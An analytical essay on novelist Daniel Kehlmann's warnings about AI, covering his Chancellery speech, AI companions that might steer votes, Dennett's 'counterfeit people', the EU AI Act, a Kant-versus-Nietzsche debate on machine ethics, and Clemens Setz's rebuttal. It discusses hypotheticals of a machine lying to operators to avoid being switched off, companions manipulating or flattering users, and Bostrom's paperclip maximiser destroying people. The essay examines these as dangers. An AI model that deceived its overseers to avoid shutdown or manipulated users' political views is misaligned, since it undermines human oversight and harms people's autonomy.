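LMU's *KI und Literatur* (2025) reports Schröter's suggestion that there may be a niche market for books free of AI, an idea close to Kehlmann's luxury segment. Buyers would need some assurance that no AI had been used. Software can't provide it, so publishers would have to trust authors, and readers would have to trust publishers. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a leading detection program recognised 97 per cent of the texts from models that had received only instructions, but 3 per cent of those from models with further training.

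These disputes all concern AI-written books, the form of competition that worries Kehlmann least. Testing his forecast about AI companions would instead require following regular novel readers for a few years and recording what they gave up once they started talking to a companion every evening.

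## The dangers he sees for society and from advanced AI

Kehlmann fears that artificial companions will one day advise their users on politics, which troubles him more than the readers they may cost him.

### The Chancellery speech

In July 2024 Kehlmann spoke at a cultural ceremony in the Federal Chancellery in Berlin. According to Dietschreit, he delivered a requiem and thoroughly spoiled the mood of the guests, who could have expected to hear that art matters and has a great future. In Dietschreit's summary, Kehlmann warned that AI takes work off people's hands but also takes control of their consciousness and exploits their needs, and that it can manufacture political opinions and destroy societies. Kehlmann also brought his warning to English readers in the related Guardian essay that year.

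The passages Dietschreit quotes are mostly about how calm people are. Kehlmann said that something was coming "for which we have no adequate instinct", and that it did not really take hold of people's minds. He thought panic would be more appropriate than the relaxed way they were watching a tsunami already visible on the horizon.

Kehlmann has a point about instinct. People fear heights and snakes with very little teaching, but a language model is a polite text box that helps with a tax return, which doesn't alarm them. If people would feel calm whether or not AI was dangerous, their calm is not evidence of safety or danger, so the case for panic depends on the particular harms he expects.

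Kehlmann wants politicians to act and doesn't think AI is unstoppable, which makes the tsunami a slightly odd comparison. Nobody can stop a tsunami, and the sensible response is to flee. Kehlmann's warning in phil.cologne's *My Algorithm and Me* assumed that people could still act, and a speech in the head of government's building makes most sense on the same assumption.

Rowohlt published the speech in a collection of his essays and speeches, *Sorgt, dass sie nicht zu zeitig mich erwecken*. The title is a line from Schiller's *Wallenstein*, in which the exhausted general asks his people not to wake him too early. In another piece in the book, Kehlmann reads Michael Haneke's film *Happy End* as a prophecy about people "who know the truth and choose delusion". They ruin the planet and go on celebrating in their beautiful houses while the sea rises. He evidently thinks people take a similar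 comfort in delusion about AI.

### Jobs, dictatorship and disinformation

At Yale in April 2026, James Surowiecki asked Kehlmann how his close relationship with AI fitted with his dystopian view of unregulated AI. Kehlmann had already said that AI can be "extremely helpful and utterly amazing" and is also very dangerous, and he then told Akhtar and colleagues what he feared.

He began with the labour market, where he had "no doubt" that AI would cause a profound upset, but he gave no figures and did not say which jobs he meant. The screenwriters he worried about in 2024 show how it could happen. A producer who can generate a first draft and hire a writer only to repair it needs fewer hours of writing and can pay less per hour. The effect on a whole economy is harder to predict, because lower prices often increase demand. A law firm that halves the price of a contract may end up drafting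 more contracts. "Upset" is therefore a safer prediction than mass unemployment, though it would still be bad for people who have to change occupation at fifty.

Kehlmann briefly mentioned among his worries "even the kinds of dictatorships you might be able to create with it", but did not describe them. Meghan O'Rourke spoke of surveillance and "AI-first war" in the same conversation, and the danger is probably easiest to see in surveillance. Dictators have always needed many helpers to read letters, listen to telephone calls and keep files. Some are lazy, some take bribes, and a few take pity. A government that could hand the reading and listening to software would depend on them much less.

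Kehlmann's family history shows how much such gaps can matter. According to Dietschreit's account of the collection, Kehlmann's father used forged documents to be classed as a "half-Jew" rather than a Jew under the Nazis' racial laws. The Nazis still sent him to a concentration camp, and he got out only by chance. Forged papers and luck are more likely to save someone from an administration of tired clerks than from one that can compare every record with every other in seconds. Kehlmann's novel *The Director* deals with another kind of helper, the film-maker G. W. Pabst, who made films under the Nazi regime. A dictator who can generate his own films has less need to win over film-makers like Pabst.

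Kehlmann also called AI "a terrifying source of disinformation". Language models make it easy to produce plausible text in any quantity. Sending a ministry letters from a thousand invented citizens once took a room full of writers and can now be done in an afternoon. O'Rourke said that whenever she goes online she is surrounded by manufactured language, which she finds deadening. Still, it is usually harder to get people to read and believe propaganda than to write it, and most people give little attention to letters from strangers. Kehlmann's most original worry is about a machine that already has its user's attention and trust.

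### Companions with political opinions

He expects people to be surrounded by artificial friends, and probably artificial romantic partners. "And then, imagine that these artificial beings will tell people whom to ...", he said at Yale. He thinks YouTube and TikTok are already making people crazy, but that this is nothing compared with what is coming.

A video platform chooses among existing videos, and it guesses what will hold a viewer from what he has clicked on and how long he watched. A user tells an AI companion about his divorce and his fear of losing the flat in his own words. It composes an answer for him alone, and it can return to the subject the next evening. Ayad Akhtar had described the earlier stage in a lecture in Newark in 2021. He spoke of "selected affinities", a play on "elective affinities", because he felt that automated systems were increasingly choosing what people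 attached themselves to. Users of a companion would become attached to the system itself.

O'Rourke gave a reason to think such a system could find the right approach to each person. She called language models "exquisitely responsive" and said they find where someone is vulnerable. A researcher had told her that the coronavirus exploited whatever weakness a patient had, in the lungs or the heart, and she thought the models did something similar to people who engage with them emotionally. In an election campaign, such a system might send a lonely voter messages about belonging and an anxious voter messages about burglars.

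But O'Rourke also said that developers design these models to please, which complicates Kehlmann's scenario. A companion that kept contradicting its user about politics would soon lose him, so a company that depends on subscriptions has good reason to let its companions agree with their users. That would harden opinions more than it would change them. Companions would tell people how to vote only if somebody put another aim above keeping the customer happy. It isn't hard to imagine an owner with political ambitions doing so, or a government that can threaten the company, or a party that pays for the service.

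Even a weak influence could decide a close election. Suppose ten million voters use the same companion, and it changes the vote of one in a hundred (both figures are invented). If those 100,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two moves by 200,000 votes. Human friends give political advice too, but each of them reaches far fewer people. Journalists can watch a television advertisement and criticize it, but they have no access to millions of private conversations.

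The danger therefore depends a good deal on how many companies provide the companions, because rival products pushing users in different directions would partly cancel each other out. It also depends on how much a trusted program can influence how people vote, and for this Kehlmann gave the Yale audience an analogy but no evidence. O'Rourke expects some movement the other way, with AI making people see the value of in-person friendship.

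### Counterfeit people and the hope for regulation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had warned of a closely related danger in The Atlantic in 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his main claim that AI now allows anybody to make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real in many digital environments. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", capable of destroying economies and human freedom, and he wanted the law to forbid anyone to create them. He thought the harm would be general, as it is with counterfeit money. Forged banknotes hurt even people who never receive one, because once enough circulate, every shopkeeper has to distrust every note.

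Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist and grouped it with similar warnings by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He also found it notable that Dennett harshly criticized the AI community, which included many of his own admirers, and companies such as Google and OpenAI. Dennett's philosophy was not known for leading people to a left-wing critique of the economy, so the industry could hardly dismiss him as one of its usual opponents.

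Dennett's ban would help against the thousand invented citizens who write to a ministry, but much less against Kehlmann's artificial friends, because a companion does not have to deceive anyone about what it is. O'Rourke knows that Claude is a program, and she was still struck by how quickly people treat such programs as human and how susceptible they are to language in the first person. Users of a companion already know when they sign up that it is a machine, so a label would give them no new information. Lawmakers who shared Kehlmann's fear would have to regulate what a companion may say about an election, who may pay for its opinions, and how much it may remember about the person it talks to.

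On the Berlin stage in March 2025, Kehlmann expressed a general hope for such regulation "as a European", in Mäder's words. The European Union had adopted its AI Act the year before. The act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious, and it prohibits certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The duty to inform people addresses Dennett's worry. The ban on manipulation might in principle cover a companion that steers votes, although it would be hard to prove manipulation in a conversation that felt to the user like a chat with a friend. European law also has much less power over what American companies build at home than over what they sell in Europe.

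### Kant or Nietzsche

Kehlmann told the Yale audience that there was "something even bigger" than these social dangers. If AI continues to develop at the same rate, he said, people will be part of "a gigantic philosophical experiment" that shows whether Kant or Nietzsche was right about morality.

Kehlmann's choice of Kant reflects a long-standing interest. He began a doctoral thesis on the sublime in Kant but gave it up for his novels, according to the author note in *Der bestirnte Himmel über mir* ("The Starry Sky Above Me"), his book of conversations about Kant with the philosopher Omri Boehm. In Kehlmann's novel *Measuring the World*, the young Gauss travels to Königsberg to discuss a new geometry with Kant, the one man who might understand it, and finds him senile and asking for sausage.

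Kehlmann summarizes Nietzsche as saying that there is no such thing as ethics and that the weak invented morality to make stronger people feel bad about killing them. This is unfair to Nietzsche, who thought that the strong had a morality of their own, and it sounds more like Callicles, the ruthless young politician in Plato's *Gorgias*. But it still serves Kehlmann's purpose, because if morality is only a trick for restraining the strong, a machine far stronger than people might recognize the trick and act without restraint.

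Kant believed that moral duties follow from reason alone and therefore apply to every rational being. His test, the categorical imperative, is to act only on a principle that one could want everybody to follow. A machine might consider lying to its operators so that they will not switch it off. Its principle would be to lie whenever lying is useful. If everybody followed that principle, nobody would believe what anyone said, and lies would no longer work. The machine cannot consistently want everybody to follow its principle, so it ought not to lie. Kant also demanded that one never treat a person merely as a means, which rules out manipulation, because a manipulator bypasses another person's judgment instead of appealing to it.

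Kehlmann himself adds that machines with much greater powers of reasoning would be "much more convinced than even we ourselves are" that they should not kill people, lie to them or manipulate them. He hopes and believes that Kant is right, and at times he feels that this is "our only chance". Kehlmann's claim about machines has some support in Kant, who thought that a perfectly rational being would follow the moral law without feeling it as a command, because no desire would pull it in another direction. Boehm and Kehlmann devote a chapter to why the categorical imperative also holds for angels, and at Yale Kehlmann mentioned angels again, alongside aliens and computers.

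The argument works only if all good reasoners arrive at the same ethics, and Kehlmann himself gives a reason to doubt this. In the conversations with Boehm he says that mathematics is the only discipline that constantly makes progress, because every proof holds for ever. Proofs in philosophy are less secure. Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* with theorems and proofs, like a geometry text, and yet, as Kehlmann remarks, we are not all convinced Spinozists. If better reasoning reliably led to agreement in ethics, more than two centuries of very clever philosophers should have come closer to it. He could reply that humans don't yet reason well enough, but then nobody can know beforehand what better reasoners will conclude.

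Even Kantians disagree about what Kant's principle requires. Kant notoriously argued that one may not lie even to a murderer at the door who asks where one's friend is hiding. Boehm and Kehlmann devote a chapter to this case, which they say has a solution. A powerful machine that adopted the strict view would be dangerous for anyone in hiding, or for anyone who needed forged papers, as Kehlmann's father did. Boehm also mentions a common criticism of Kant, that a humanism defended by a system of rational arguments can lose contact with human beings and slide into terror like Robespierre's.

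The word "reason" is also ambiguous. Engineers call a system capable when it solves problems, and it can be superb at finding means to an end without any judgment of whether the end is decent. Kant's practical reason also requires a free being that can examine its own aims and reject them. The title of another chapter in the book with Boehm asks whether Eichmann could think. Adolf Eichmann was capable in the engineer's sense, since he organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps with great efficiency. At his trial he claimed to have lived by Kant's moral teaching, and he could even recite its principle.

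The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalizes the distinction in his orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine wants only to make as many paper clips as possible, and it pursues this goal brilliantly, even turning people into paper clips. By intelligence Bostrom means skill in reasoning from ends to means. A Kantian can therefore accept that such a machine is possible and add that it is not fully rational, since it never questions its goal. That reply would defend Kant's view, but it would not protect people from the machine. Kehlmann's hope requires that machines become rational in the full sense as they become more capable, and nothing in Kant's ethics implies that they will.

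A machine that worked out its duty would still have to act on it, which people constantly fail to do. Kehlmann's essay on Haneke is about people who know the truth and do nothing. A machine might not be greedy or lazy, but its training gives it other tendencies, and these could override its moral conclusions in the same way.

"Our only chance" also leaves out a possibility. David Hume believed that reason by itself sets no goals and only serves what a being already wants. He explained morality through the sympathy people feel for one another. If he was right, a machine's behaviour depends on its goals, and its developers have at least some influence over those. People could then be safe with machines even though Kant was wrong, provided the developers did their work well. This hope is less inspiring than Kehlmann's, but people can act on it.

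It is also doubtful whether the experiment would give a clear result. Claude has learned from books full of human moral thought, and its developers have trained it to be helpful, so its considerate remark to O'Rourke about her limited time may not be an early sign that reasoning machines discover respect for persons. A model trained this way would produce such sentences whether or not it had worked anything out for itself. The same doubt would apply to good behaviour by much stronger machines, and if they behaved badly, a Kantian could always say that they had not really been reasoning.

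Kant's argument would also give people obligations to machines. If machines are rational beings, it is wrong to use them merely as tools, and a company that owns millions of them and deletes them at will would have a lot to justify. In the Yale conversation, Kehlmann discussed only what machines would owe us.

### Clemens Setz on fear as marketing

The Austrian novelist Clemens Setz, who has studied AI for years, thinks people should be much less frightened. In *Clemens J. Setz*, an interview for the magazine News, Sichrovsky and Zobl (2026) asked him in October whether AI would destroy humanity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just raised the alarm at the same time. Setz called the coverage "brilliant, gigantic marketing".

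He explained this with the example of the mobile phone, which gives people relief and pleasure, though they also suspect that it listens to them and makes them stupider. Feeling guilt and reassurance at once, he said, makes them absolutely loyal to the product. In his view, talk of the apocalypse creates even stronger loyalty to AI by making the daily use of a chatbot feel extreme and giving the product the aura of a god. Setz even thinks this is why errors such as invented facts persist, since users become more attached to a god that never quite satisfies them.

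This explains well why frightening statements don't necessarily hurt sales. It doesn't show that they are false, because a company can profit from a true warning. Setz was also responding to the companies, not to Kehlmann, who has no AI product to sell and gave his Chancellery speech more than two years earlier.

Setz's other objection comes closer to Kehlmann's concerns. Stories about human extinction, he said, have a conjuror's moment: because the machine is hyperintelligent, you cannot imagine how it will act, and therefore it can destroy you. Setz considers this logically inadmissible, a piece of theology. He is right that being unable to imagine how a machine will act does not by itself show that it can destroy us. But a beginner at chess who cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves still knows she will lose, because she knows the grandmaster is trying to win. The danger therefore depends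 on the machine's goals, a question that neither Setz's objection nor Kehlmann's appeal to Kant settles.

Kehlmann and Setz have similar views on AI companions. Setz told Sichrovsky and Zobl that AI would be dangerous in one respect, because it would lead to psychoses on a massive scale worldwide. He said that developers train AI to be helpful, so people carry a selfless monk in their pocket who agrees with them and reinforces their worst and least sociable traits. He would prefer something more like a father, who is sometimes turned away and offers resistance. He said some constant users already talk quite differently about their projects, as if they were in the first, adoring phase of a relationship with a psychopathic narcissist who never turns on them. Kehlmann fears a companion that leads its user, while Setz fears one that always goes along with the user. A law against political advice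 from machines would address only Kehlmann's fear.
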